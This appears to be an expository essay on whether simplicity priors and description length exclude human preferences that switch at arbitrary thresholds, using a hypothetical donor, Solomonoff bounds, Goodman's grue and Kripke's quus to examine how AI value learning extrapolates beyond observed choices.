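# Do simplicity penalties rule out human preferences that switch at arbitrary thresholds?

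## What the question asks

A simplicity penalty is any feature of a learner that makes it favour simpler hypotheses among those that fit the data equally well. Such penalties are common in statistics and machine learning, where they are often called Occam's razor. They also matter in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. If people learn what they value, and learners avoid needless complexity, then human preferences should not contain unexplained breaks, and a machine could extend them to new cases with some confidence. It is not obvious, however, that this conclusion follows.

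Suppose a donor supports a charity that treats a deadly disease. She values each extra person the charity saves, up to the 7,413th, and is indifferent to any beyond that. She has no reason for stopping there, and the number 7,413 plays no other part in her life. If u(n) is the score she gives to saving n people, then u(n) = n up to 7,413, and u(n) = 7,413 from there on. Her preferences are odd but consistent, because she never ranks the same two outcomes in opposite orders.

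The rule u is her preference function. A preference function ranks or scores options, and it can describe a person's values or be a model fitted to her choices. A switch is a point on some scale (number, time, distance, amount) where a preference function changes its rule. Her switch is at an arbitrary threshold because nothing else in her values, biology or surroundings explains its location. A gerrymandered preference joins unrelated rules at arbitrary thresholds. For example, she might count people up to 7,413, then only left-handed people up to 20,000, then postage stamps.

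A preference function is an idealisation. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a real donor may have no view about the 7,414th person until someone asks. A penalty on needless complexity is also compatible with complex human values. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that an AI that did the right things without looking any further at humans would need to contain a large amount of data about what to prefer. A preference function can be long because people care about many things, even if it contains no arbitrary thresholds.

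### Two senses of "learned"

Acquired preferences are those the donor develops through experience, teaching and innate drives. The learner is the donor herself, and the data are whatever has happened to her. The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed one account of this process, shard theory, which CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises. In this account, when a person sees a friend smile, her brain's reward centre activates. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the event, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. This creates an influence on her decisions that becomes active in similar situations.

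Estimated preferences are a model that an observer or a machine fits to her choices. Here, her donations are the data and the learner is the observer. Inverse reinforcement learning works this way, inferring a reward function from behaviour. So does reinforcement learning from human feedback, which commonly fits a reward function to people's comparisons between outputs. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe them, both methods assume that a person approximately maximises a sum of numerical rewards, then search for rewards that would explain what she did.

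Suppose the charity has only ever offered the donor chances to save 500 people or fewer, and she has taken every one. An observer with a simplicity penalty compares "each person counts" with "each person counts up to the 7,413th". Both rules fit every donation, so he picks the shorter one. The penalty affects only his estimate of her preferences, which her life had shaped before he looked at the records. If her preferences do switch at the 7,413th person, the penalty has led him to the wrong estimate. Or her brain may favour simplicity and give her no switch, while an observer with a bad method estimates one anyway.

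The two learners may also favour different kinds of simplicity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the simplicity of a single hypothesis depends on the language that describes it, so a change of encoding can make a short hypothesis long.

Inferring the donor's values from the observer's penalty requires an extra assumption, that the process which formed her preferences favours roughly what the observer favours. Sterkenburg and colleagues find a similar implicit assumption in recent explanations of why large neural networks predict well. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect good prediction with the simplicity of a whole class of models, where a simple class is one that is not flexible enough to fit just any data. Those theorems hold whether or not the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable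 theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, so a preference for simple individual models is a substantive assumption about the target, even though the word "simplicity" makes it look like just good method.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, puts more trust in the simplicity of individual models. He relies on bounds that cap a model's expected error at its error on the sample plus a term that grows with the model's compressed size. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which is again an assumption about the problem. Their answer looks right for the donor's case. The observer is comparing two individual models, and he may be right to bet on the shorter one, but the evidence for that bet has to come from how people acquire preferences.

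### The argument

With both senses in view, the argument against arbitrary switches runs as follows.

1. Learners penalise complexity.
2. A switch at an arbitrary threshold adds complexity to a preference function without improving its fit to the data.
3. So learned preference functions lack such switches.
4. Human preferences are learned preferences.
5. So human preferences lack such switches.

Each step has a weak point. Premise 1 doesn't specify which kind of complexity a learner penalises or how heavily. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, an essay on how AI training might go wrong, reports that the choice of simplicity prior can make the probability of a catastrophic learned value function arbitrarily large or small.

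Premise 2 fails wherever the data contain the switch. If the donor's parents praised her for every person up to the 7,413th and scolded her after that, a rule with the switch fits her upbringing better than the simple rule does. Neural networks can also learn arbitrary details, despite any bias they have towards simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a set of training images with random ones, and standard networks still learned them almost perfectly.

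Step 3 moves from "penalise" to "lack", and a penalty by itself only makes something less likely.

Premise 4 may be only partly true. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* supports it, arguing that genes cannot hardcode circuitry that fires exactly when a person is thinking about death, because the brain encodes learned concepts differently from person to person. If so, genes probably cannot hardcode a break in preferences at the 7,413th stranger either. But genes can change what a person wants without any learning. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay critical of shard theory, gives the example of sex drive, which rises at puberty because the innate reward function develops.

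The conclusion follows only if "learned" has the same meaning throughout the argument. Someone who supports step 3 with facts about machine-learning methods and premise 4 with facts about childhood is using the word in two different senses.

### Three distinctions

A learner can rule out a solution or only make it improbable. One that considers only straight lines rules out curves, whatever the data. Wilson contrasts such restrictions with what he calls soft inductive biases, which favour some solutions "without entirely ruling out any solution". His running example is a polynomial with many terms, f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ, and a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, so that the penalty on a coefficient rises steeply with its power of x. This learner returns a straight line when the data points lie on one, and uses higher powers as needed when they lie on a curve. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*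 (2026) draws the same contrast and counts weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights in a neural network, among the soft biases.

To use made-up numbers, suppose an observer starts at odds of 10,000 to 1 against the donor having a switch at 7,413, and each refusal to give beyond that point is 20 times as likely if the switch is real. After three refusals, the odds against the switch fall to 1.25 to 1. After a fourth, they are 16 to 1 in favour. If he had started with a probability of zero, no number of refusals would have raised it. If nobody ever makes her an offer beyond 7,413, the odds stay at the 10,000 to 1 against set by the simplicity penalty.

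Some preferences switch sharply at a threshold that isn't arbitrary, because there is a reason for where it falls. A patient may welcome each extra milligram of a painkiller until the dose approaches a lethal one, and then want no more. A shopkeeper may be glad to sell beer to a customer on her eighteenth birthday but refuse her the day before. The lethal dose explains the patient's threshold, and the legal drinking age explains the shopkeeper's. Legislators could have picked another age, but for the shopkeeper the statute is a fact about his surroundings. Such a switch also adds little to the description length of a preference function (the number of bits in the shortest program for it) if the learner already has to know the lethal dose or the statute for other purposes.

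If 7,413 were the population of the donor's home town, her rule would be that she cares about her neighbours, and her threshold would rise by a hundred if a hundred people moved in. So an observer who finds a sharp break should ask whether it could move without anything else changing. If it could, the threshold is arbitrary.

**Switches in values and switches in behaviour.** A second hypothetical donor's concern fades gradually. Helping the nth person is worth 74,130/n dollars to her, and the charity needs ten dollars per person. She pays for the 7,413th person, whom it is worth exactly ten dollars to her to help, and refuses to pay for the 7,414th, for whom the value is about a tenth of a cent less. She looks just like the first donor in the charity's records, but there is no switch in what she values. Her behaviour switches because the value of helping one more person gradually falls below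 ten dollars, and she can only give or not give.

The two women behave differently when the price changes. At nine dollars per person, the first still stops at 7,413, while the second continues to 8,236.

How abrupt the stop looks also depends on how consistently a person acts on her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With utility in dollars and β at 1, the second donor pays for the 6,000th person with a probability of about 91%, for the 7,413th with 50%, and for the 9,000th with 15%. With β at 10, the probability is practically 100% for the 6,000th and practically zero for the 9,000th, though her values are the same. A sudden change in conduct is therefore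 weak evidence of a switch in values, and a gradual change does not rule one out, since noise can blur a real switch.

### Why it matters for AI alignment

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf will encounter situations that person never faced. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong, an alignment researcher, calls the extension of human concepts to new situations "the very center" of the alignment problem. He says that some extensions are trivial, since a car in a slightly different colour is still a car, but that in other cases it is not clear what to do.

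The donor's case might not be as trivial as it looks. Suppose a system has learned from her gifts, none of which concerned more than 500 people, and must now choose between saving 5,000 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 20,000. If each person counts equally, the gamble is worth 10,000 to her and the system should take it. If she has the switch, the gamble is worth about 3,700 and the system should save the 5,000. The two models predict the same choices for all her past gifts but lead to opposite decisions here.

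Ordinary testing would not expose the problem. Learning theory defines a model's true error as the probability that it misjudges a case drawn from the same source as the training data. If that source contains no offers above 500 people, the two models have the same true error, and no sample from it, however large, can tell them apart. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes this point for reward models, which predict which outputs people will prefer. It notes that a test on held-out data from the same source shows whether the model has learned that source's preferences, but only a test in a different domain shows whether what it learned is useful there. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn their objectives from people, lists unreliable outputs on novel inputs among the main ways a learned reward fails.

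Optimisation makes such cases more common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the outputs of a system optimised against it. A system optimised for high scores tends to produce outputs in the cases where the preference data constrain the reward model least. In the donor example, these are cases involving large numbers of people, because the score under "each person counts" rises without limit as the number grows.

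A system that extends her preferences past 500 people relies on those preferences not switching at some hidden threshold above 500. If they do switch, the system will spend her money on people whose rescue means nothing to her. A designer who caps the estimate to prevent this risks having the system pass over people she would gladly have paid to save.

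## What a switch costs in description length

The argument against arbitrary thresholds assumes that a switch makes a preference function more complex. How much more depends on the definition of complexity, and the most general one is description length. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains that any program that prints an object and then stops is a description of that object. The object's description length is the length of the shortest such program.

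*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares two numbers, each a thousand digits long. The first is all 9s, so a one-line loop can print it. The second is random, so a program that prints it has to contain all thousand digits. The first therefore has a far shorter description. Measuring description length in bits requires fixing a programming language.

### From bits to odds

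A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis H with description length K(H) a starting probability of 2^−K(H), so each extra bit of description halves that probability.

These probabilities must add up to at most 1, and they do if no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one. Suppose you write a program by flipping a coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The chance that the flips produce a particular 30-bit program is 2^−30. The same run of flips can't produce two different programs, because one would then be the beginning of the other, so the chances for all programs add up to at most 1. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves this result, known as Kraft's inequality, and its converse, that any set of lengths satisfying the inequality belongs to a code in which no program begins another.

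The minimum description length principle, or MDL, is a practical counterpart to the simplicity prior. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out the simplest version, in which the best hypothesis H for data D minimises L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data using the hypothesis.

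*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains the second term with a message from Alice to Bob. In the donor's case, suppose Bob has the list of offers the charity made, and Alice has to tell him which ones the donor accepted. Alice first sends a rule that assigns probabilities to the donor's answers. She then sends the answers in a code that uses −log₂ p bits for an answer to which the rule gives probability p. An answer with probability 1 takes no bits, and an answer with probability 1/8 takes three. A longer rule is worth sending only if it saves more bits on the answers than it adds. If the starting probability of each rule is 2^−L(H), the rule that gives the shortest message is also the most probable one given the data.

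### The price of a switch

Let U be the rule "each person counts", t a threshold, and B whatever rule applies beyond it. The preference function with a switch is "if n is at most t, follow U; otherwise, follow B".

A program for this function needs U, an if-then clause, the number t, and B. Since the program already contains U, B adds only K(B|U), the length of the shortest program that produces B when U is available free of charge. The switch therefore adds about this much to the description length of U:

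bits for the clause + K(t) + K(B|U)

This is an upper bound, because a shorter program might exist. But even a shorter program would need the bits for t. Anyone with a program for the switching function and a program for U can run both on 1, 2, 3 and so on until they disagree, and the last number before the disagreement is t. The two programs together therefore contain all the information needed to find t. If U has no connection with t, that information must be in the program for the switching function.

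Twenty bits are enough to give each of the million possible thresholds up to one million its own label, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Few thresholds have a much shorter description. Only 1,023 binary strings have fewer than ten bits, so at most about one threshold in a thousand could have a description that short. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives the general result that at least half of all strings of a given length cannot be shortened by more than one bit, and at least three quarters cannot be shortened by more than two. A typical threshold t in this range therefore takes about 20 bits to describe.

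This assumes a language in which t has a known maximum of a million. Without a known maximum, the program also has to mark where the number ends. One code in Bédard's notes does this by putting the number's length in front of it. In that code, 7,413 takes 19 bits and a number just under a million takes 28. 20 bits is about right for the donor's threshold under either scheme.

The description length of B varies much more. Beyond the 7,413th person the donor is indifferent, so her B is very short: "add nothing further". A complete reversal, under which each further person saved makes the outcome worse, needs only U and a minus sign. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the brevity of negation in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They count negating both a reward function and the decision procedure that acts on it among the basic operations that a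 reasonable programming language should express in a short program.

Switching to a rule unrelated to U can add many more bits. If the donor cared only about postage stamps after the 7,413th person, the program would have to define a postage stamp, and U would not help with that. K(B|U) would then be roughly as large as K(B). If B were a whole second system of values, it could take as many bits as U did.

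Description length therefore depends on how long an instruction is, regardless of how much the instruction changes. This is the opposite of what anyone worried about harmful extrapolation would want, because a switch from wanting people saved to wanting them left to die adds far less description length than a switch to stamp collecting. Koolen and de Rooij (2013) offer an alternative in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, which covers data that follow one predictor for a while and then another. In one of their models, the predictors are ordered, for example by the value of a parameter, and jumps between neighbours are more probable than jumps between distant predictors. If the parameter were the value of saving one more person, a reversal from +1 to −1 would be a long jump.

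The table puts made-up but plausible numbers on three switches. The odds compare each with the plain rule U before any data come in.

| Switch | Clause and B | Threshold | Total | Odds against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, or reversed, after 7,413 | 10 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits | 1 billion to 1 |
| Indifferent, or reversed, after 10,000 | 10 bits | 7 bits | 17 bits | 130,000 to 1 |
| Only postage stamps count after 7,413 | 60 bits | 20 bits | 80 bits | 10^24 to 1 |

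The switch at 10,000 is about 8,000 times as probable as the one at 7,413 because a program can write 10,000 as ten to the power of four. Bédard makes the same point by counting syllables. "Ten to the ten" has four, while a description that lists the digits of 637,291,037 has 18.

A simplicity prior also favors round numbers in prediction. Suppose an observer has seen n ones in a row and uses such a prior to predict the next digit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the probability of a zero as 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. This is near 1/n for most n but higher when n has a short description, so a zero is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. The treatise defends this result by pointing to the many simple numbers in nature and technology, such as the cell counts in a growing embryo as its cells double. It adds that an observer who has lost count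 would average over many values of n, which smooths out the peaks at simple numbers.

Hamzi and Dingle (2024) point out in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* that more data following a single trend can make a learner less confident that the trend will continue. An observer who has seen the donor accept 10,000 offers in a row should be slightly less sure that the donor will accept the next one than after 9,871.

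A threshold that isn't a round number can also have a short description. Hamzi and Dingle take a short equation that multiplies a number by roughly 2.5 at each step while the number is small. They start from a tiny value that is easy to describe, and record 0 while the result is below one half and 1 once it is above. This produces a run of about 50,000 zeros, followed by ones. The equation and starting value determine the length of the run, so it takes few bits to describe even though it looks arbitrary.

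### One threshold or any threshold

One particular switch adds thirty bits to the description length. A designer whose system will extend the donor's preferences beyond 500 people also has to worry about switches at other thresholds, since one at 6,902 or 88,310 would mislead the system just as badly.

The probability of a switch at some threshold up to a million is the sum of the probabilities for each threshold. A million times 2^−30 is about 1 in 1,000. Only the 10 bits for the clause and B remain, because the 20 bits for t specified one threshold out of a million, and the broader claim doesn't specify one. So a prior that gives odds of a billion to one against a switch at 7,413 gives odds of only about a thousand to one against a switch somewhere in that range.

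The designer may not know what the donor would switch to, either. By Kraft's inequality, the probabilities of all possible rules B also add up to at most 1, and their sum could be close to 1. If the clause accounts for 4 of the 10 bits, the probability that her preferences switch at some threshold to some other rule could approach 1 in 16. Many of those changes would be trivial, but the probability is still far higher than one in a billion.

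How much of this probability lies beyond 500 people depends on the code for t. With 20-bit labels, every threshold has equal weight, so watching her accept every offer up to 500 removes only one part in 2,000 of the probability of a switch. Bédard's code, which has no maximum, gives shorter numbers more weight, and thresholds up to 500 hold about 88% of the total. The same 500 acceptances then remove most of the probability of a switch, so extrapolating beyond 500 looks much safer.

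Description length penalizes preferences with several arbitrary thresholds much more than preferences with one, because each switch needs its own clause, its own t and its own B. Two switches at 30 bits each add 60 bits, which means odds of about 10^18 to 1 against. Even summed over all the places where the two thresholds could fall, the total probability of two switches is one in a million or less. The case against preferences with several switches is therefore strong, even if the case against a single switch isn't.

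MDL and the simplicity prior can also lead to different decisions. An MDL learner picks a single hypothesis, so it settles on U and ignores the 1 in 1,000 chance of a switch. A learner that keeps the whole prior still gives the possible switches some weight. That weight hardly matters when the choice is between 5,000 people for certain and an even chance of 20,000, but it might if one of the possible switches were a reversal and the stakes were very large.

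### How evidence repays the cost

Suppose the charity makes the donor offers beyond the 7,413th person, and she refuses them. People are not perfectly consistent, so let each refusal have a probability of 0.9 under the switching rule and 0.1 under the plain rule. A refusal then takes about 0.15 bits in Alice's message with the switching rule and 3.32 bits with the plain one, so each refusal favours the switching rule by about 3.2 bits.

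The switching rule starts with a 30-bit penalty, which puts the odds against it at about a billion to one. After nine refusals the odds still favor the plain rule by about 2.8 to 1, but after the tenth they favor the switching rule by about 3.2 to 1.

That was a lucky run, since on these figures a donor who has the switch would still accept one offer in ten, and each acceptance subtracts 3.2 bits from the evidence for the switch. On average the observer would need about 12 offers to make up the 30 bits, which is still not many. The penalty is fixed and applies only once, while the evidence keeps growing as long as the donor keeps choosing.

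It takes even less evidence to show that a switch exists without locating it. Suppose she has accepted every offer up to 500 and the only later offers concern the 9,000th person. Any threshold from 500 to 8,999 fits these data equally well, and those 8,500 thresholds together have a starting probability of about 1 in 126,000, or 17 bits. Six refusals are enough to make a switch somewhere in that range more probable than the plain rule. Locating it at 7,413 would take offers on either side of that number. A two-part MDL code can save bits in a similar way by stating t less precisely, since, as Yang and colleagues note, the precision of the parameters affects the balance between the two parts of the message. Stating a threshold below a million to the nearest thousand takes only 10 bits.

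If the charity never goes past the threshold, L(D|H) is the same for both rules, and the gap stays at 30 bits.

Gilboa and Samuelson (2009), in *Preferring Simplicity*, argue that learners cannot avoid relying on some such prior. They imagine an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 1, 2, 4, 8. Most people would say 16, but one candidate says 7 and supports his answer with a polynomial that gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 7. The four given numbers cannot show that he is wrong. He lacks an order of preference among the theories that fit. Gilboa and Samuelson show that, under fairly mild conditions, a learner who tries simpler theories first will do better in the long run than one who looks only at fit.

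Gilboa and Samuelson's argument gives an observer a good reason to prefer "each person counts", but it depends on the learner continuing to receive data. A learner who tries theories in order of simplicity drops one when an observation contradicts it and moves on to the next. Without offers past 7,413, no observation can contradict "each person counts". Gilboa and Samuelson also allow that the order might come from plausibility, social norms or aesthetic taste. An observer who knew of some reason for donors to stop giving could therefore try a switching rule early and still test theories in order.

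### Solomonoff's bound

The best-known guarantee for learning with a simplicity prior comes from Ray Solomonoff. His method combines the predictions of all computable hypotheses, weighting each by 2^−K. Here M is the combined prediction, and μ is the true probabilities of the donor's answers, including any switch in her preferences.

Since μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, M gives any sequence of answers at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. In bits, predicting with M instead of μ costs at most K(μ) extra, however long the sequence. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) derives the same inequality for ordinary mixtures, where the extra cost is at most −log₂ of the starting weight of the best model, or one bit for two equally weighted models. Because every inaccurate prediction uses up some of this allowance on average, the total error is limited too:

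expected sum of (M − μ)² over all predictions ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 / 2

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* and *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) give the bound in this form for yes-or-no sequences. The right-hand side in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* is twice as large because its sum counts the error on both possible answers.

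If the donor's true preferences contain the 30-bit switch, K(μ) is about 30 bits larger, and the limit on total squared error rises by 30 × 0.693 / 2, or about 10.4. A completely confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 1, so the switch allows the equivalent of about ten such mistakes over an unlimited number of offers. This fits the earlier calculation, since a learner that put the probability of refusal at 0.1 when it was really 0.9 would build up a squared error of 6.4 over ten refusals.

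For a learner with plenty of feedback, an arbitrary threshold in someone's preferences is a modest and temporary problem. The prior gives every computable switch a nonzero probability, and the learner will eventually predict the donor's choices well on both sides of the threshold. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls the bound the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The method is uncomputable, so a real system can only approximate it and may do worse.

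That bound doesn't specify when the errors will occur, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a second bound, on the errors still ahead after n observations. Its main term is K(μ|x), the description length of the true source μ for a learner who already has the history x. In the treatise's example, the source repeats a complicated picture that takes a million bits to describe. The limit on future errors is enormous at first but falls close to zero once the picture has been shown, because the history then contains it. Similarly, after five hundred accepted offers, the donor's concern for people adds almost nothing to the limit. But those offers contain no information about a switch at 7,413, so the 30 bits for the switch still count towards the limit, and the system will make wrong predictions when it first deals with larger numbers.

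The bound also counts every error equally, whether it is a wrong prediction about one more person or a wrong decision about 20,000 people. A system that acts on the donor's behalf may make the larger error before it can learn from the smaller one. If it never finds out what she would have chosen, it doesn't learn from its mistakes, and Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply, because it covers only predictions of answers that the learner later sees.

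## Whether "arbitrary" depends on the language used

The bit counts for the donor's switch were based on a language with a short phrase for "each person counts" and no short phrase for her odd pattern of concern. In a different language, her pattern could take fewer bits to describe than "each person counts". The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about scientific hypotheses in the 1940s and 1950s, using an invented colour word.

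### Grue and quus

Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, say 1 January 2036, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2037.

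In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) distinguishes this puzzle from David Hume's older problem of induction. Hume doubted that past regularities justify predictions at all. Goodman asked why people accept one of these predictions and dismiss the other when both extend a past regularity.

Whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, "grue" needs a date, unlike "green". But suppose a community grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where "bleen" describes things that are blue if first observed before 2036 and green otherwise. Its members would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2036, and bleen otherwise".

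Scorzato gives a more extreme version, in which any theory, however messy, can be reduced to one short hypothesis by inventing a symbol Ξ such that the whole theory amounts to Ξ = 0. A language could likewise have a one-letter word for a preference function that covers people up to the 7,413th, left-handed people up to the 20,000th, and postage stamps after that.

Saul Kripke, another philosopher, raised a similar problem about the rules that people follow. He defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. All his earlier answers fit quus as well as plus, so Kripke asked what makes it true that he meant plus by "+" all along. He may have once told himself to "carry on in the same way", but that doesn't settle the question,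 because those words could also have had a quus-like meaning.

Both problems apply to the donor. We can say that a person "counts" if the donor thinks saving that person makes the outcome better. We can also say that the nth person "quounts" if n is at most 7,413 and the person counts, or if n is more than 7,413 and the person doesn't count.

| Preference function | In terms of "counts" | In terms of "quounts" |
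|---|---|---|
| No switch | Everyone counts | Everyone quounts up to the 7,413th, and nobody after |
| Switch at 7,413 | Everyone counts up to the 7,413th, and nobody after | Everyone quounts |
| Switch at 6,902 | Everyone counts up to the 6,902nd, and nobody after | Everyone quounts except the 6,903rd to the 7,413th |

For a speaker who has "quounts" as a basic word, the ordinary humanitarian is the one whose concern changes at an unexplained number. *Law without law* (2017) gives the same kind of pair, with a yes-or-no test on a string of digits and a second test that reverses the answer once the string has more than some large number N of digits.

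Grue raises a problem about prediction, both for the donor's brain as it learns what to care about and for an observer who wants to know what she will do next. Quus raises the further problem of whether there is any fact about which preference function she has. Even when she said that everyone counts, she might have meant "counts" in a sense that changes past some threshold.

### Replies from usage and measurement

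Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", so they should keep predicting with "green". By the same standard, an observer should describe the donor as caring about people, since that is how people have always explained such gifts.

Entrenchment counts against a threshold at 7,413, as expected, but it allows others. "Teenager" is an entrenched word, and a father who worries about his children only while they are teenagers has preferences that switch at their thirteenth and twentieth birthdays. Both thresholds come from the way English forms its number words. Entrenchment also reflects how a community talks. It can guide the observer's estimate, but the donor's brain need not have relied on that vocabulary when it acquired her preferences.

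Richard Swinburne suggested a test that doesn't depend on usage. When two words lead to conflicting predictions, people should trust the one they can apply without knowing the time or place. You can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but you can't tell whether it is grue. The test works for emeralds, but preferences about numbers depend on the number. Even though the second donor's concern fades gradually, nobody can say what one more person is worth to that donor without knowing n. A test that rejects every rule mentioning n would therefore reject far more than arbitrary thresholds.

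Scorzato also requires a theory to list the quantities it assumes someone can measure directly, and he compares the complexity only of formulations that preserve the precision of those measurements. The Ξ trick fails because nobody can generally measure Ξ as a central value with an unbroken margin of error. Grue has a similar problem near its date. Likewise, suppose a clerk knows that the donor has just paid for the 7,400th person, give or take fifty. He knows that this person counts, but he can't tell whether the person quounts. An observer with imperfect records therefore has a reason to prefer "counts", but this doesn't show that the same reason applied to the donor's brain.

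### The invariance theorem

Supporters of description length have a mathematical reply. Let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the description lengths of x in two general-purpose programming languages. The invariance theorem states that some constant C satisfies

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| < C

for every x. Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, explains why. A programmer can write an emulator in the first language, which is a program that runs any program from the second. Anything with a short program in the second language then has a program in the first that is longer only by the emulator. The same works in the other direction, so C is about the length of the longer emulator.

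*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares talking in terms of grue to programming in a language with no multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. That sounds hopeless, but if the language can also add, subtract and halve, one line restores multiplication:

xy = (F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y) / 2

So the strange choice of basic function adds at most about one line to any program.

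Unfortunately, a switch takes about one line to describe too. On the earlier figures, defining "quounts" in terms of "counts" takes about 30 bits. That would hardly matter in a description of everything a person values, but the case against the donor's switch rested entirely on a 30-bit difference. Making "quounts" the basic word instead of "counts" changes the odds from a billion to one against the switch to a billion to one in favour of it. The theorem still holds, because the length of each rule changes by only 30 bits, but one rule gets longer and the other shorter, so the difference between them changes by 60.

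Emulators for real programming languages can be far longer than 30 bits, so the theorem allows much larger reversals. Endress therefore calls it misleading to say that the choice of language doesn't matter "up to a constant additive factor". The theorem limits how much each description length can change, but changing the language can still change which of two things is simpler. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) makes the same point about a learner predicting the next digit after a run of zeros. On a "gruesome" machine, which has unusual basic operations, a string that changes from zeros to ones can have a shorter program than a string of all zeros.

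The usual answer is that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate, because learners with different simplicity priors eventually make nearly the same predictions. A learner with "quounts" as a basic word would start out almost certain that the donor stops at 7,413. Each accepted offer beyond that number would provide 3.2 bits of evidence against this belief, so about ten acceptances would overcome the learner's initial confidence. *Law without law* resolves its own version of the puzzle the same way, noting that its theorem guarantees a stable pattern only once the observer has seen enough digits.

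But after 500 accepted offers, all below the threshold, a learner with "counts" and a learner with "quounts" still disagree about the 7,414th person. Neth adds that the convergence result covers ideal learners that no computer can run, and that computable approximations don't always converge. So a defender of the method has to give up either the guarantee of eventual agreement or the hope that a real learner could use the method.

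One part of the argument from description length holds in any language. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* distinguishes the length of one hypothesis from the number of bits needed to specify an arbitrary member of a whole class. Short programs are equally scarce in every language, so most thresholds up to a million still take about 20 bits to specify. In a language with "quounts", the switch at 7,413 takes no extra bits, but a rule that switches at 6,902 has to specify two exceptional numbers, which takes about 60 bits. A simplicity penalty still favors ordinary concern for everyone over that rule by a billion to one. But the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that 7,413 is among the thresholds that take many bits for a particular learner, or that "everyone counts" takes few.

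### Natural properties

The symmetry would break if some ways of grouping things were better than others regardless of anyone's language. David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argues that some are. He counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, so any two objects share infinitely many properties. Only a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are relevant to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. "Green" isn't perfectly natural, but it is much more natural than "grue".

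*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams, 2011) shows how this could supply a standard of simplicity. Lewis imagines a canonical language that contains logical vocabulary and a word for each perfectly natural property. The fewer symbols a property's definition needs in that language, the more natural the property is. Lewis wanted a fixed language because he noticed a version of the Ξ trick. If F means "being such that theory T holds", then "something is F" conveys all of T in one short sentence. In the canonical language, F would need a definition as long as T.

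By this standard, the ordinary humanitarian's rule is simpler. Lewis writes that quaddition, his name for adding by quus, is "worse by a disjunction" than addition, because its definition joins two rules with an "or". The definition of "quounts" does the same.

Lewis thinks that physics is the best guide to the perfectly natural properties, and Williams doubts that anyone could define shoes, string or sealing wax in terms of physics alone. "Person" would be no easier to define. That difficulty matters less for the donor's switch, because both rules contain "person" and only one contains the extra clause and number. It matters more when the rule beyond the threshold introduces a new subject, such as postage stamps, because nobody knows how many symbols of fundamental physics it takes to define one.

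Williams considers using English as the standard instead. Definitions would then be short, but the choice looks ad hoc, since French or Mandarin would be equally justified. He also proposes treating "more natural than" as basic, without using definitions. It is then unclear how to rank whole interpretations, because A can be more natural than B on most words, B more natural than C on most words, and C more natural than A on most words.

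Even if the canonical language exists, learners may not use it. A brain or a machine could store an unnatural distinction as a single unit, and its simplicity penalty would then be small for preferences based on that distinction.

In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, Norton replies without relying on a canonical language. He argues that green and grue are perfectly symmetrical only in contrived circumstances. If that is right, other facts usually give a reason to prefer one over the other. A donor who really stops at the 7,413th person needs some way of keeping count, such as a memory, a notebook or a limit on a standing order, which a donor who cares about each person as the case comes up does not need. An observer who knew how the donor's brain worked could check for a counter, whichever words he used to describe what he found.

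### Desires that fit the same behaviour

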